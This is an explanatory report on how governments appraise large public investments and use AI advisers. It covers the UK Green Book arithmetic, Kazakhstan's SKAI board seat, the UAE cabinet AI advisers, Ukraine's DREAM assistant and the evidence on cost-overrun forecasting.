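# Delegating Large Public-Investment Decisions to AI Advisers

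## How do governments choose large investments, and what does an AI adviser do?

Governments pay for roads, railways, dams, power lines and the expansion of state-owned companies out of limited budgets, and most have a set procedure for deciding which projects to fund. The main part of this procedure is appraisal, which means assessing a proposal's costs, benefits and risks before committing money. Economists, engineers and accountants have traditionally done this work. Some governments now also use AI advisers, which are AI systems that provide forecasts, rankings or recommendations for a decision that a person or board formally makes.

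An AI adviser's contribution depends on where in the procedure it is used. The British procedure is a good example because the Treasury (the finance ministry) publishes it in detail and many other countries have borrowed it, according to HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025* (2025). The sums are also large. HM Treasury's *Infrastructure Pipeline includes £73 bn more investment supporting skills, jobs and growth* lists 1,234 planned British infrastructure projects, programmes and funds, totalling £791bn of public and private money over ten years.

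### One proposal from start to finish

British departments must follow HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026) whenever they propose significant public spending. In an invented example, a transport department wants to refurbish the ageing station buildings on a busy railway. The department is the promoter, the body that wants the project and will have to deliver it. Its officials start with the rationale. They explain why the government should act, describe what would happen if it did not ("business as usual"), and set objectives precise enough to measure later. One objective might be "Cut the average walk from street to platform by two minutes by 2032", which could be met in several ways. "Build new ticket halls" would be a poor objective because it fixes the answer in advance.

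The department's analysts then draw up a long list of ways to meet the objectives. The Treasury recommends splitting each option into five choices: its scope, the physical or policy solution, who delivers it, how fast, and who pays. In workshops with engineers, commercial staff and outside experts, the analysts rate every choice green, amber or red and record why. They drop the red choices and combine the rest into a short list of about five options. This normally includes business as usual, the cheapest option that just meets the objectives, a front runner, and a more ambitious and a less ambitious version of it.

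The analysts wait until this stage to estimate each option's costs and benefits in detail, over its whole life and in money where they can. They raise the costs and reduce the benefits to offset optimism bias, the tendency to underestimate costs and project durations and overestimate benefits. They then use the results to choose a preferred option and present it to the decision-makers in a summary table that shows effects without a monetary value alongside those with one.

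A proposal goes through three successive documents: a strategic outline case containing the long list of options, an outline business case containing the preferred option, and a full business case written once suppliers have bid. Under HM Treasury's *Treasury Approvals Process for projects and programmes* (2026), the department's own reviewers examine the case first. If the spending exceeds the department's limit, the Treasury must also approve it, and spending without that approval is irregular. The Treasury's spending team for the department scrutinises the case. The National Infrastructure and Service Transformation Authority, a body of specialists within the Treasury, also reviews the biggest schemes. One condition for being in this group is a whole-life cost above £1bn, so a £1,000m station programme is right at the threshold. "Mega projects" start at £10bn.

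For schemes in the group, the department's minister and its accounting officer (the senior official who answers to Parliament for its spending) must both sign the strategic outline case. The analysts never make the choice, and HM Treasury says that the Green Book is neither an algorithm nor a test that proposals must pass, and that ministers may weigh political considerations too. In a state-owned company or a public investment fund, a board usually takes the minister's place.

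Evaluation takes place after construction, when someone compares what happened with the forecasts in the appraisal. It matters for later proposals too, because the Treasury wants departments to base their optimism adjustments on their own past forecasting errors.

### The project in numbers

Suppose the station programme costs £1,000m now and brings benefits of £70m a year for 30 years, the period that HM Treasury prescribes for refurbishing existing buildings. (Roads, railways and new buildings get 60.) The benefits add up to £2,100m, but analysts do not simply add them. People generally prefer to have good things sooner, so analysts discount: they shrink each future amount according to how far off it is. With a discount rate *r*, and with general inflation already stripped out, a benefit *B* that arrives in year *t* has the present value

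*B* ÷ (1 + *r*)^*t*

At a discount rate of 3.5%, the £70m due next year is worth £67.6m today, and the £70m due in year 30 is worth £24.9m. All thirty payments together are worth about £1,287m today.

Net present social value = present value of benefits − present value of costs = £1,287m − £1,000m = £287m

Benefit-cost ratio = present value of benefits ÷ present value of costs = £1,287m ÷ £1,000m = 1.29

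"Social" means that the analysts count effects on everyone living in the country, such as passengers' time, sales that station shops lose during the works, and carbon emissions, as well as the department's own spending.

British officials used the 3.5% rate for more than two decades, and it was still in the February 2026 edition of the Green Book. University of York (2026) reported that the government cut it to 3% in the autumn 2026 Budget. At 3%, the same stations yield benefits of £1,372m, a net value of £372m and a ratio of 1.37. The example keeps the 3.5% rate because the British appraisals whose results can be checked so far used it.

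The extra £85m comes partly from evidence and partly from judgement. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026) explains that the old rate was the sum of three terms: 0.5% for impatience, 2% because future people will probably be richer and so gain less from an extra pound, and 1% for the risk of catastrophe. The review recommended a 2% risk-free rate plus 1% for the risk that a project's benefits rise and fall with society's overall fortunes. Data on growth can settle some of this, but not how much weight a benefit should lose merely for coming later. Freeman and Groom acknowledge that some schools of thought would set the impatience term at zero.

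HM Treasury rejects the method of ranking all projects by benefit-cost ratio and funding them from the top down until the money runs out. That method would be roughly right if every effect had a price, the budget were the only constraint and no project changed the value of another, but these conditions rarely hold. The Treasury tells officials to use the ratio only to compare options that serve the same objectives, and never to set a minimum ratio for approval. It also tells them to accept that a project with a ratio below one may still be good value if it brings large benefits that nobody can price, such as national security. The ratio also doesn't show who gains and who pays.

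Another weakness of the ratio is that it depends on whether analysts count an effect as a benefit or as a reduction in costs. If £200m of the stations' benefits consists of lower carbon emissions, counting it as a benefit gives a ratio of 1.29, while counting it as a reduction in costs gives £1,087m ÷ £800m, or 1.36. The net value is £287m either way. A ratio also doesn't show a project's size, so a £10m scheme with a ratio of 2 ranks above the stations but adds only £10m of net value. Projects also affect one another. In October 2026 the UK government's *PM puts communities first in government investment rules shake up* announced business cases for whole places, on the grounds that officials undervalue a housing scheme and a transport scheme when they appraise them separately.

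### Where an AI system can enter

The term "AI adviser" covers quite different systems. One kind is a statistical model trained on past projects, which uses a few facts about a new project, such as its type, size and location, to predict a number such as its final cost. Its builders can leave some finished projects out of the training data and measure how far off the model's predictions for them are. The model can't help decide whether the stations deserve refurbishing, and the number of comparable finished projects limits how much it can learn.

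A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, has learned from vast amounts of text and takes instructions in ordinary words. It can read a 300-page business case, write the code that computes a net present value, and argue for or against an option. Its reliability is harder to state because it does so many different tasks, and an official can infer little about the accuracy of its cost forecasts from a low error rate at summarising documents. In a team of agents, several language models use tools such as spreadsheets and databases and pass tasks to each other. One may collect evidence while another builds the cost model and a third looks for mistakes. The team may also use a statistical model for its forecasts. It can produce a whole appraisal, making hundreds of intermediate choices that no official has seen.

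An AI adviser can largely determine a decision through forecasting alone, which seems the most modest of its possible jobs. The adviser supplies only a cost or a passenger number, while analysts still write the appraisal and the minister still signs. But if the adviser puts the cost of the stations at £1,300m, the net value drops from £287m to about minus £13m.

Drafting the long list gives the adviser another kind of influence, because options left off it are not considered and do not reach the minister's summary table. The Treasury's safeguard is the workshop, which produces a written reason for every rating. But a language model can write those reasons in seconds, so a well-argued paragraph is no longer evidence that people deliberated.

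An AI system can also review what others have drafted by checking the arithmetic, comparing assumptions with earlier cases and flagging departures from the guidance. Government analysts have begun to prepare for such uses. *GAD's Annual Report and Accounts 2025 to 2026* says that the Government Actuary's Department quality-assured more than 25 models across government and is developing tools for using language models in complex analytical work. If a department used the same language model to draft and review a case, the review would be less useful than it appeared, because whatever caused an error in the draft could also cause the model to miss it in the review.

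Ranking a portfolio goes further, because the adviser must compare stations with flood defences and prisons on a common scale. If it uses the benefit-cost ratio, it automates a way of ranking projects that the Treasury tells officials to avoid. A scale that combines several measures depends on weights that somebody has chosen, and the minister should know who chose them.

In the most extreme case, a board may give an AI system a vote. On a board of nine, that vote decides the outcome only when the other eight members split evenly, so its formal power is small. The system could well have more influence through a recommendation that all the human members read before the meeting.

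### From advice to decision

These uses range from informing a decision to making it. An adviser has the least influence when it supplies a figure that officials weigh against other figures. It has more when it recommends a single option, and more still when officials see only the proposals it has passed, or when its recommendation takes effect unless somebody objects in time. At the far end of the range, the adviser makes the decision itself and no person has to act.

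A system's formal position on this range can differ from its real one. Delegation means letting another party make a choice, and a government can delegate formally or by routinely adopting whatever the other party recommends. For example, a minister might approve all forty of an adviser's recommendations. If the minister would also have approved the opposite recommendation in each case, then the adviser's output alone determined the results, even though the minister formally made every decision.

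A minister who has approved forty recommendations may be acting out of habit, or may have studied each case and agreed because the advice was good. We can't tell which without knowing what the minister does when the advice is wrong, and if all the advice so far has been sound, that hasn't been tested. Habit can also affect the analysts. If they stop making their own estimates because the adviser's always prevail, a sceptical minister has no independent estimate to check the recommendation against.

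HM Treasury sometimes lets a department approve its own business cases, but only for projects that meet stated conditions, which exclude novel or contentious ones. A Treasury minister must agree, and the Treasury must confirm the arrangement in writing and can take the power back at any time. The guidance states that departments may not treat silence as consent. Delegation to an AI adviser by habit has none of these features. Nobody grants it, so it has no start date and there is no document to withdraw.

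### What sets these choices apart

Much of what researchers know about how officials use machine advice comes from smaller decisions, such as individual benefit claims. A benefits office may settle thousands of claims a month, so a faulty system produces a pattern of errors that auditors can find, and the office can often correct a wrong decision with a payment. But a department may approve only a handful of billion-pound projects in a decade, all different, which is too few to establish from its own experience whether an adviser is any good.

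The results also arrive late. At a discount rate of 3.5%, the station programme's cumulative benefits exceed its cost only in the 21st year. By then the minister and most of the analysts will have left, and the department will have replaced the AI system many times.

A government can rarely undo such a choice, and correctly ignoring money already spent makes it even harder to reverse. HM Treasury tells analysts to ignore costs that nobody can recover, which is sound economics. Suppose the true benefit of the stations is £30m a year, worth about £552m in present value. That is less than the £1bn cost, so the programme should never have started. But if the department discovers the error after spending £600m, and half-finished stations are worth nothing, the remaining £400m still buys £552m of benefits. The department should then finish the stations, even though society ends up £448m worse off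 than if it had never started.

Finally, the answer depends partly on value judgements, such as which discount rate to use and how to weigh benefits to rich and poor. To weight benefits by income, analysts using the Green Book formula divide the national median income by the median income of the group that benefits, and raise the result to the power of 1.3. A pound of benefit to a group with half the national median income then counts as £2.46. The Treasury requires analysts to show the unweighted figure as well, so that decision-makers can see the effect of the weighting. They cannot see it if an AI adviser gives them only one ranking with the weights built in.

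## Where do governments already take AI advice on investment?

Most governments that use AI in public finance use it to predict or to sort, and few ask it what to fund. The OECD's *Public financial management* reports that finance ministries have concentrated on predictive systems and done little with prescriptive ones, which recommend an action. Sweden's financial management authority, for example, forecasts GDP with machine learning, and France's tax agency uses AI to identify municipalities heading for financial distress. Brazil's treasury uses it to classify government spending, which cut the work from 1,000 hours to 8. Korea's dBrain+ links 63 systems and agencies and applies AI to budgets, risk and performance. The OECD regards AI in this field as more of an assistant or adviser than a replacement for human decisions.

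Kazakhstan has given an AI system a vote on the board of its sovereign wealth fund, and the United Arab Emirates has given one an advisory seat in its cabinet. Officials in Britain and Ukraine and at the World Bank are building AI tools that help people prepare or review projects but have no seat on any governing body.

### A vote on the board in Kazakhstan

Kazakhstan's government owns the national railway, the power grid company and much of the country's energy and mining industry through a holding company, Samruk-Kazyna. Kemelova (2026), in *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna*, puts its assets at $96bn. The prime minister chairs the board, and the government, as the only shareholder, elects the directors. According to Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees*, the board's work in 2025 included the fund's budget and five-year plan, bond issues, buying and selling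 stakes in companies, and monitoring large construction projects.

On 26 September 2025, an AI system called SKAI (Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence) joined the board of Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund. In *First in the Region* (2025), the fund called SKAI a "digital independent member" with voting rights and promised more transparent governance and better-informed decisions. SKAI runs on Alem LLM, a Kazakh language model. Its developers claimed in 2025 that it processed Kazakh better than ChatGPT or Gemini (Marabai, *Your country's sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine*, 2025). That ability would help SKAI read Kazakh board papers, but it isn't evidence that SKAI can judge investments such as a gas pipeline.

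SKAI can access the board's decisions since 2008, the relevant laws, the fund's internal rules and information on the fund's whole investment portfolio. It runs on a supercomputer belonging to Kazakhtelecom, one of the fund's companies, and doesn't use the open internet, so someone has to supply any outside market data.

It is less clear how the model uses the archive. The Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025) reports that the fund uploaded all board documents since 2008 and trained SKAI "accordingly". This could mean that engineers trained the model further on the documents, changing its internal parameters, or that they left the model unchanged and gave it a way to look up documents when a question comes in. Lookup would make it easier for a director to check a recommendation, because the system could point to the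 past board decision it relied on. A model that has only been trained on the archive may misstate that decision and has no reliable way to show where a claim came from.

With either method, an archive of decisions mainly records what the board approved. SKAI can use it to learn which investments paid off only if someone has added their results. The fund's descriptions of the system include no test of its forecasts against results.

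At its first meeting, in October 2025, SKAI presented figures showing that the fund's companies had bought 721bn tenge of goods from Kazakh producers in nine months, 75% more than a year earlier. Nurlan Zhakupov, then the fund's chief executive, reported that the group had used 99% of the money allocated to major investment projects. An analyst with a spreadsheet could have produced SKAI's figures, so the meeting is not evidence of how the system judges an investment.

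The most specific account of SKAI's votes comes from Ablaikhan Ospanov, the fund's managing director for digitalisation, who spoke at a government briefing in January 2026. BAQ.KZ's *SKAI в "Самрук-Казына"* (2026), in Russian, reports him as saying that each meeting takes three to seven questions and that SKAI issues a conclusion on each one and votes on that basis. He said that SKAI and the other directors had voted in favour on practically all of them, and he didn't identify any exceptions. SKAI had taken part in six of the seven meetings since its election, so on his figures it had cast between 18 and 42 votes. The fund's annual report gives each director's attendance but not individual votes.

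A long run of votes in favour is hard to interpret because managers and committees usually weed out weak proposals before a board votes. A very good adviser would support most of what remained, but so would a system that approves anything resembling past approvals. The fund could tell the two apart by showing SKAI a proposal with a serious flaw planted in it. It could also ask directors to record their views before they read SKAI's conclusion, which would reveal whether the conclusion ever changes anyone's mind.

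SKAI's vote will rarely decide the outcome. The board had eight members at the end of 2025, including SKAI, and decides by simple majority. If everyone votes, SKAI can block a proposal only when the seven human directors split four to three in favour and the chairman has no casting vote. SKAI is also not a member of the audit committee or the nomination and remuneration committee, where directors examine matters in detail before the full board votes.

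Sixteen of the board's 21 meetings in 2025 were absentee meetings, in which directors vote without gathering to discuss the papers, so SKAI's written conclusions may have more influence. If directors receive SKAI's conclusion before voting, it may be the only comment they read besides management's case and any committee recommendation. The fund hasn't disclosed when directors see it.

SKAI's status on the board varies between documents. Samruk-Kazyna announced it as an independent member, but the fund's *Board of Directors*, part of its sustainability reporting for 2025, lists SKAI among eight directors and counts only four, all human, as independent. The fund's *Information on Compliance/Non-Compliance with the Code of Corporate Governance* mentions only an AI-based system that the board has used since September 2025, not an AI director. Kazakhstan's financial regulator says only a natural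 person can be a director, according to TASS's *В Казахстане сочли незаконным прецедент с назначением ИИ управленцем АО*. Some months later, a stock exchange notice, KASE's *Composition of SWF Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors changed* (2026), put the board at "eight people", which is correct only if SKAI is one of them.

The fund's lesser-known AI tools may matter more for its investments. The fund runs more than 35 AI agents in areas including finance, procurement and investment, and plans to extend them to the companies it owns. Samruk-Kazyna's *Artificial Intelligence as a Strategic Tool* sets a target of taking up to 70% of decisions with AI support within two years. The fund defines neither "decision" nor "support", so an agent that summarises quotes for office chairs could count as much as one that estimates the return on a power station. Meeting or missing the target would therefore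 not show how much AI advice influences the fund's large investments.

The fund is also merging these agents into a single assistant. One SKAI tool could then help managers write a proposal, and another could recommend it to the board. Samruk-Kazyna's *Annual Report 2025* names the model behind the AI board member but not the models behind the agents, so outsiders can't tell whether the same model would do both jobs.

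Two official accounts of the board's work in 2026 do not mention SKAI, although short press summaries may have omitted it. The Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Olzhas Bektenov Chairs Meeting of the Board of Directors of Samruk-Kazyna* (2026) reports that the directors reviewed 64 investment projects worth 38.6tn tenge in the spring. Kazpravda's *Бектенов провел заседание Совета директоров «Самрук-Қазына»* (2026) reports that there were 69 projects worth 43.8tn tenge by the autumn, and that the prime minister criticised the fund's managers for missing deadlines.

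The fund's leadership has since changed. Trend's *Kazakhstan detains heads of Samruk-Kazyna and KTZ over corruption suspicions* (2026) reports that anti-corruption officers detained Zhakupov on 11 November, but does not report any connection with SKAI. When the government appointed a successor on 1 December, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev complained of ineffective boards of directors and delayed projects, Kemelova reported. The government has a month to prepare a reform of the fund, which could change the board and SKAI's place on it.

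### An advisory seat in the Emirati cabinet

The United Arab Emirates has given its AI system less formal power than SKAI has, but a much wider reach. In June 2025 the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026. It would also join the Ministerial Development Council, a committee of ministers, and the board of every federal body and government company. According to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces government reshuffle*, the system is to support decisions, analyse them in real time and give technical advice. Since government companies make their own investments, it could comment on many more projects than SKAI, which sits on one board.

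In April 2026 the UAE government renamed its Ministerial Development Council the Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development. The council, chaired by Deputy Prime Minister Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed Al Nahyan, reviews policies, laws and strategies submitted by federal bodies and makes recommendations to the cabinet. It also supervises federal AI projects and evaluates ways to improve services in sectors such as transport, energy and housing. The change is part of a plan to move half of the government's sectors, services and operations within two years to agentic AI, which carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, according to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid renames Ministerial Development Council*. This target has the same weakness as Samruk-Kazyna's 70%, because it measures how much AI the government uses and not whether its decisions improve.

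The UAE cabinet approved the Cabinet AI Advisor on 2 September 2026. It consists of 32 specialised AI advisers that analyse policies and legislation, estimate their effects, look at practice in other countries, make recommendations to ministers, and follow up on decisions and their implementation. The prime minister said one aim is to speed up the study of projects, according to *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, sets out three messages* (2026), a report from the state news agency WAM.

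The cabinet also approved a system for issuing decisions that day, which may turn out to be more important. Khaleej Times' *UAE launches 32 AI Cabinet advisers to support government decision-making* (2026) says decisions will be issued "within a governed framework", supported by agentic AI and the Cabinet AI Advisor, so that the government's work continues without interruption. This might mean only that AI drafts and circulates decisions for ministers to approve, or it might mean that some decisions take effect without ministers discussing them. The second arrangement would give the system far more power than an adviser's seat, and the announcement doesn't include the rules that would show which one the cabinet meant.

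The government has kept building the infrastructure for such systems. In October the renamed council discussed rolling out AI agents and connecting ministries to FedAI, a shared national platform for agentic AI. It also discussed policy on government infrastructure assets at that meeting, but WAM's *Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development reviews progress on FedAI* (2026) does not indicate that AI advice played any part. The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026) reports that the cabinet approved FedAI on 25 November.

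These announcements show that the cabinet has adopted the systems, but not what difference they have made. The announcements from June 2025 to October 2026 don't name any investment on which an AI system advised, or any recommendation that ministers rejected. They also don't explain how the National Artificial Intelligence System of 2025 relates to the 32 advisers of 2026, or which models they use.

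Some of this secrecy is ordinary. Most governments keep cabinet papers confidential, including the advice of human officials, and the Emirati system's principles protect the confidentiality of the matters put before it. The cabinet could still report how many recommendations it received and how many it changed or turned down, without revealing what they concerned.

### Tools that review and prepare projects

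Some AI tools have no formal role in the decision but work on a project's documents long before a minister or board sees them. Britain's Assure Assist, formerly Scout, helps with assurance reviews, in which people from outside a large government project examine whether it is likely to succeed. Reviewers have limited time and must choose which questions to pursue, so Assure Assist suggests some. For the station programme, it might suggest asking whether the contractor's schedule allows for the nights when trains still have to run. The reviewers investigate these questions and write the report.

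The tool identified appropriate lines of enquiry with 92.5% accuracy in a test that finished by June 2025, according to Government Project Delivery, the website of the British civil service's project managers. The website does not give the number of projects tested, the scoring method or who judged what was appropriate.

If the tool suggested 40 lines of enquiry and experts considered 37 of them appropriate, its accuracy would be 92.5%. But if the project had 60 issues worth investigating, the tool would have found only 62% of them, and the 23 it missed might include the one that later doubled the cost. If "accuracy" instead meant the share of the experts' own questions that the tool also found, the result would be more impressive, although the tool might also have suggested hundreds of useless questions. Either way, the figure concerns the choice of questions. It doesn't measure whether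 reviewers got the right answers, whether they would have thought of the same questions unaided, or whether any project went better as a result.

Government Project Delivery describes Assure Assist as ready to support reviews of the government's major projects, but gives no results from live reviews. The programme that developed it has closed, and departments are meant to adopt its tools in their normal work. The same programme published the government's first common standard for project data in December 2025. The standard may matter more in the long run, because people and statistical models can't easily compare projects when departments record costs and delays in different ways.

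The World Bank's prototypes begin earlier, when officials are still defining the project. Kai-Alexander Kaiser, a public-sector specialist at the Bank, presented them to finance officials in Paris in February 2026. One agent coordinates specialised agents that draw on international good practice, the country's investment rules and project data. People guide the work and validate the results. The design covers the stages from a short concept note through feasibility studies to selection and implementation. Its intended users include finance ministries, the bodies that propose projects, outside consultants and lenders.

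Finance ministries have good reason to want AI help, even though human experts already produce their appraisals. Kaiser (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Better Public Investment Outcomes*, points out that governments often pay consultants for a cost-benefit analysis whose quality they can't judge. The ministry may never see the spreadsheet behind it, and so can't test what happens when the assumptions change. An AI tool would give officials more control than they have now if it showed them those calculations, but not if it only delivered another finished analysis.

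Kaiser acknowledges that much work remains to turn a prototype into a system that a ministry can rely on. The ministry would need rules for its use, secure computing, skilled staff of its own, and money for maintenance and access to the models. The presentation includes no results from projects prepared this way.

Ukraine has gone further in connecting an AI tool to a working investment system. Its ministries, regions and municipalities prepare, appraise and monitor public investments on an online platform called DREAM. The platform holds more than 12,900 projects, according to *From policy to practice*, published by the Open Contracting Partnership, a non-profit that supports DREAM. Many users are small local governments with few specialists. One local team needs about four weeks of full-time work to complete a preliminary study for a fairly small project, so ten such studies would take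 it most of a year. At busy times, the platform's staff receive more than 850 requests for help a day.

The DREAM AI Assistant answers questions about the rules. It retrieves relevant passages from an approved collection of laws, manuals and guidelines, and a language model writes an answer based on them. Each answer is traceable to its source and carries a date and version number, so a user can check whether it relies on an outdated rule. This safeguard works well when an official text contains the answer, such as which documents a school renovation needs, but it would help much less with judging whether the school is worth renovating, which no law or manual answers.

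The developers tested the assistant in April 2026 with a focus group of community representatives, who rated it 4.33 out of 5 on average. The participants liked it, but a fair test of its advice would compare its answers with those of experts, and a test of its value would compare projects prepared with and without it.

The plans give the assistant more influence each year. In 2027 it is due to check feasibility studies for missing indicators and inconsistencies, partly by comparing new submissions with earlier validated ones. This should make appraisals more consistent, but if the earlier studies were too optimistic, a new study with more cautious figures might look inconsistent. In 2028 and 2029 the assistant is due to model alternative investments and show where public money might achieve most. By then it would be advising on what to build as well as how to fill in the application, and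 a good score for explaining the rules would not be evidence that it could advise on what to build.

### Authority and influence

SKAI has a vote, but the public record doesn't show any investment that would have gone differently without it. The DREAM assistant has no vote, but if it wrongly told a small town that its water project didn't qualify for funding, the town might never submit the project. No appraisal team, ministry or board would then have a chance to correct the mistake. Assure Assist could have a similar effect if reviewers spent their few days of interviews on its suggestions and never asked about something it had missed.

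These effects are hard to see because governments publish the figures that are easiest to collect, such as meetings attended, advisers launched, users' ratings and the share of work that involves AI. None of these measures whether an official would have decided differently without the advice. Samruk-Kazyna is well placed to do better because it already records which meetings SKAI attends, and SKAI already produces a conclusion on every question. The fund could publish those conclusions beside the board's decisions, delaying any that contain commercial secrets, and add each investment's results a few years later.

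## Is AI advice better than the forecasts governments rely on now?

The forecasts that governments use now have a poor record, so an AI adviser could improve on them without being very accurate. But analysts can already correct much of the error without AI by looking up how far similar projects exceeded their estimates. A fair test therefore compares the AI adviser with the corrected forecasts, and there is much less evidence on that comparison.

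### The record without AI

*The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (Flyvbjerg and Bester, 2021) compares forecasts with results for 2,062 public investments in 104 countries between 1927 and 2013. It measures costs, adjusted for inflation, against the estimate at the time of the decision to build. The data on benefits, such as the number of passengers, usually cover only the first year. On average, projects cost 39% more and brought 6% less benefit than estimated, but the figures differ widely between types of project.

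| Type of investment | Average cost overrun | Average benefit shortfall | Implied overstatement of the benefit-cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dams | 85–96% | 11% | 108–120% |
| Rail | 40% | 34% | 112% |
| Tunnels | 36% | 19% | 68% |
| Power plants | 36% | 6% | 45% |
| Bridges | 32% | 4% | 38% |
| Buildings | 36% | 1% | 37% |
| Roads | 24% | 4% | 29% |

The last column follows from the other two. If a railway costs 1.40 times its estimate and carries 0.66 times the forecast passengers, its forecast ratio was 1.40 ÷ 0.66 = 2.12 times the true one. Flyvbjerg and Bester put the usual overstatement at 50% to 200%, which is more than their own averages imply for roads, buildings, bridges and power plants. (They also give two different figures for dams, hence the range.)

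Some projects bring enough extra benefit to cover their extra cost. Denmark's Great Belt bridge cost 45% more than planned, but its benefits were 90% higher. In 80% of cases, though, the benefits did not make up for the overrun, and forecasts didn't improve over the 86 years studied. The true record may be worse, because managers of badly run projects often don't release their figures.

### Optimism, deception or selection

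*Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2013) gives two explanations for overoptimistic forecasts. Deluded planners honestly expect their project to go better than similar ones did, while deceptive planners understate the likely cost to win funding. A better forecast from an AI can help deluded planners, but deceptive planners already know the likely cost.

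Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui, two construction researchers in Australia, think Flyvbjerg has greatly exaggerated both causes. Forster (2018) reports their objections in *Academics clash on causes of transport cost overruns*. They argue that Flyvbjerg presents a false choice between error and lying, when projects also change a lot between the first idea and completion. They call his original sample of 258 transport projects unrepresentative and say he has no evidence that anyone intended to deceive. They also cite an Australian analysis of 836 projects, in which 66% finished on or under budget.

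In *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*, Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018) replied that the Australian analysts had no early cost figures for 68% of their projects and assumed that these had no early overruns. In the data from Flyvbjerg's team, 86% of transport projects had cost overruns. The team accepts that its sample isn't representative, but argues that the sample makes the record look better than it is.

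Much of the dispute is about which baseline to use when measuring cost overruns. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui prefer the contract price, which shows how well the contractor kept to its budget. Flyvbjerg and colleagues use the estimate at the decision to build, which shows whether the decision-makers had good information. That is the better baseline for judging an adviser. Flyvbjerg told Forster that planners repeatedly see projects change and still allow too little for changes. This is a good answer, but it doesn't establish whether planners intend to mislead, because honest optimism and deliberate deception can produce the same low estimate.

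Eliasson (2024), in *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects*, explains that overruns can occur even if nobody is optimistic or dishonest. Suppose 100 proposed projects would each cost £1,000m. Honest estimators put half of them at £800m and half at £1,200m, so the average estimate is correct. If the ministry funds only the 50 with the lower estimates, every funded project overruns by 25%.

The same thing would happen with an AI adviser whose errors were balanced, but smaller errors would reduce the overruns. If its estimates were only 5% too high or too low, the funded projects would overrun by about 5%. An AI adviser could therefore be useful even where there was no bias to correct.

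Eliasson also followed 292 Swedish transport investments through successive national plans. Cost estimates rose by 28% on average between the early and late planning stages, but by only 7% between the go-ahead and completion. A minority of projects with very large increases caused most of the rise. The government could have dropped them before construction, but it rarely drops a project once it is in the plan. A forecast is therefore most useful before a project enters the plan, when engineers may not yet have tested the soil or settled the design.

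### Reference class forecasting

Reference class forecasting means predicting a project's outcome from the recorded outcomes of similar past projects. It doesn't require AI. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's major roadworks projects* (Flyvbjerg, Hon and Fok, 2016) shows how it works in a study for Hong Kong's Development Bureau, the department in charge of public works. The bureau commissioned the study in 2012.

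To choose the class, they first collected records of the 25 most recently completed road projects costing more than HK$100m. They then left out those that had started before 1993, when officials adopted a new way of estimating risk. This left 18 projects with usable cost figures for the earliest stage of planning.

The estimated net value can depend heavily on the choice of reference class. Suppose analysts had not yet adjusted the £1,000m station programme for optimism. If they treat it as a building project and apply Flyvbjerg and Bester's averages, the cost becomes £1,360m, the benefits £1,274m and the net value minus £86m. If they treat it as a rail project, the net value is minus £551m. Station refurbishment shares features with both, and no formula determines which class is right.

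The next step is to calculate each past project's overrun and rank the results. In Hong Kong, the results ranged from 52% under the estimate to 68% over it. The decision-maker then chooses an acceptable risk of going over budget. A department with many projects might accept a 50% risk, since savings on some can pay for overruns on others. For a single large project, a 20% risk is more usual.

Analysts can then read off the uplift, the percentage they must add to the estimate. For Hong Kong's roads, it was 13% at a 50% risk and 44% at a 20% risk. Applying these uplifts to the stations, purely to show the arithmetic, gives costs of £1,130m and £1,440m. The net value is £157m at the lower cost and minus £153m at the higher one.

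A cautious minister needn't reject the stations. A budget should be large enough that the project probably won't exceed it, but the net present social value should use the average expected cost. Hong Kong's average overrun was 11%, which would put the stations at £1,110m and their net value at £177m. An AI adviser that used the cautious budget figure in the appraisal would turn down good projects.

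Flyvbjerg, Hon and Fok also compared Hong Kong's projects with 863 road projects in 34 countries. The average overrun elsewhere was 20%, and nine projects in ten overran, compared with seven in ten in Hong Kong. The difference in averages could be due to chance, and Hong Kong's results varied more from project to project.

The test left out one project at a time, calculated the uplifts from the other 17, and checked whether these would have covered the missing project's cost. The 50% uplift was enough for nine of the 18 projects, and the 20% uplift for 14. These results are close to the intended 50% and 80%, but almost any 18 numbers would have produced them, because about half would lie above the median of the others and about a fifth above the 80th percentile. A real test would apply the uplifts to projects that finished later.

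Better evidence comes from elsewhere. Eliasson cites research showing that overruns fell after Britain introduced the method. In 2012 a British transport official told Flyvbjerg and colleagues that the adjustments had become too high for the costs his department was now achieving. But *The C-BA method* (Mariani, Cellerino and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of infrastructure projects in which the British method was the worst way to set contingencies when the class was too broad.

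Reference class forecasting also doesn't distinguish between projects in the same class. If analysts add 44% to every road's estimated cost, the road with the lowest estimate still has the lowest estimate. Eliasson points out that an uplift can correct for the average overrun and still leave the government choosing the wrong projects. An AI adviser would help most if it could identify the few roads whose costs were going to double.

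### Hong Kong's warning system

Hong Kong has also built an AI-based warning system for its public works. The Project Surveillance System has monitored approved projects since October 2018, according to the Hong Kong Polytechnic University's *Recent Consultancy Projects* page. It therefore helps officials manage projects the government has already decided to fund. *Hong Kong takes a platform approach to spawn innovations* (Thian, 2025) reports that officials still use AI to look for signs of trouble in payment patterns.

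The system's developers had records of HK$450bn in spending and a combined 2,700 years of construction across all projects. The system compares a project's spending with that of past projects at the same point. The developers found that performance differed between buildings taller and shorter than 150m, and between other works planned to take more or less than six years.

A project gets a red flag if its spending is below the 5th percentile or above the 95th. It gets an amber flag between the 5th and 30th percentiles or between the 70th and 95th, and a green flag between the 30th and 70th. If new projects behaved exactly like old ones, 60% of them would have an amber or red flag. Heads of department review the amber projects, and a meeting of senior officials deals with the red ones.

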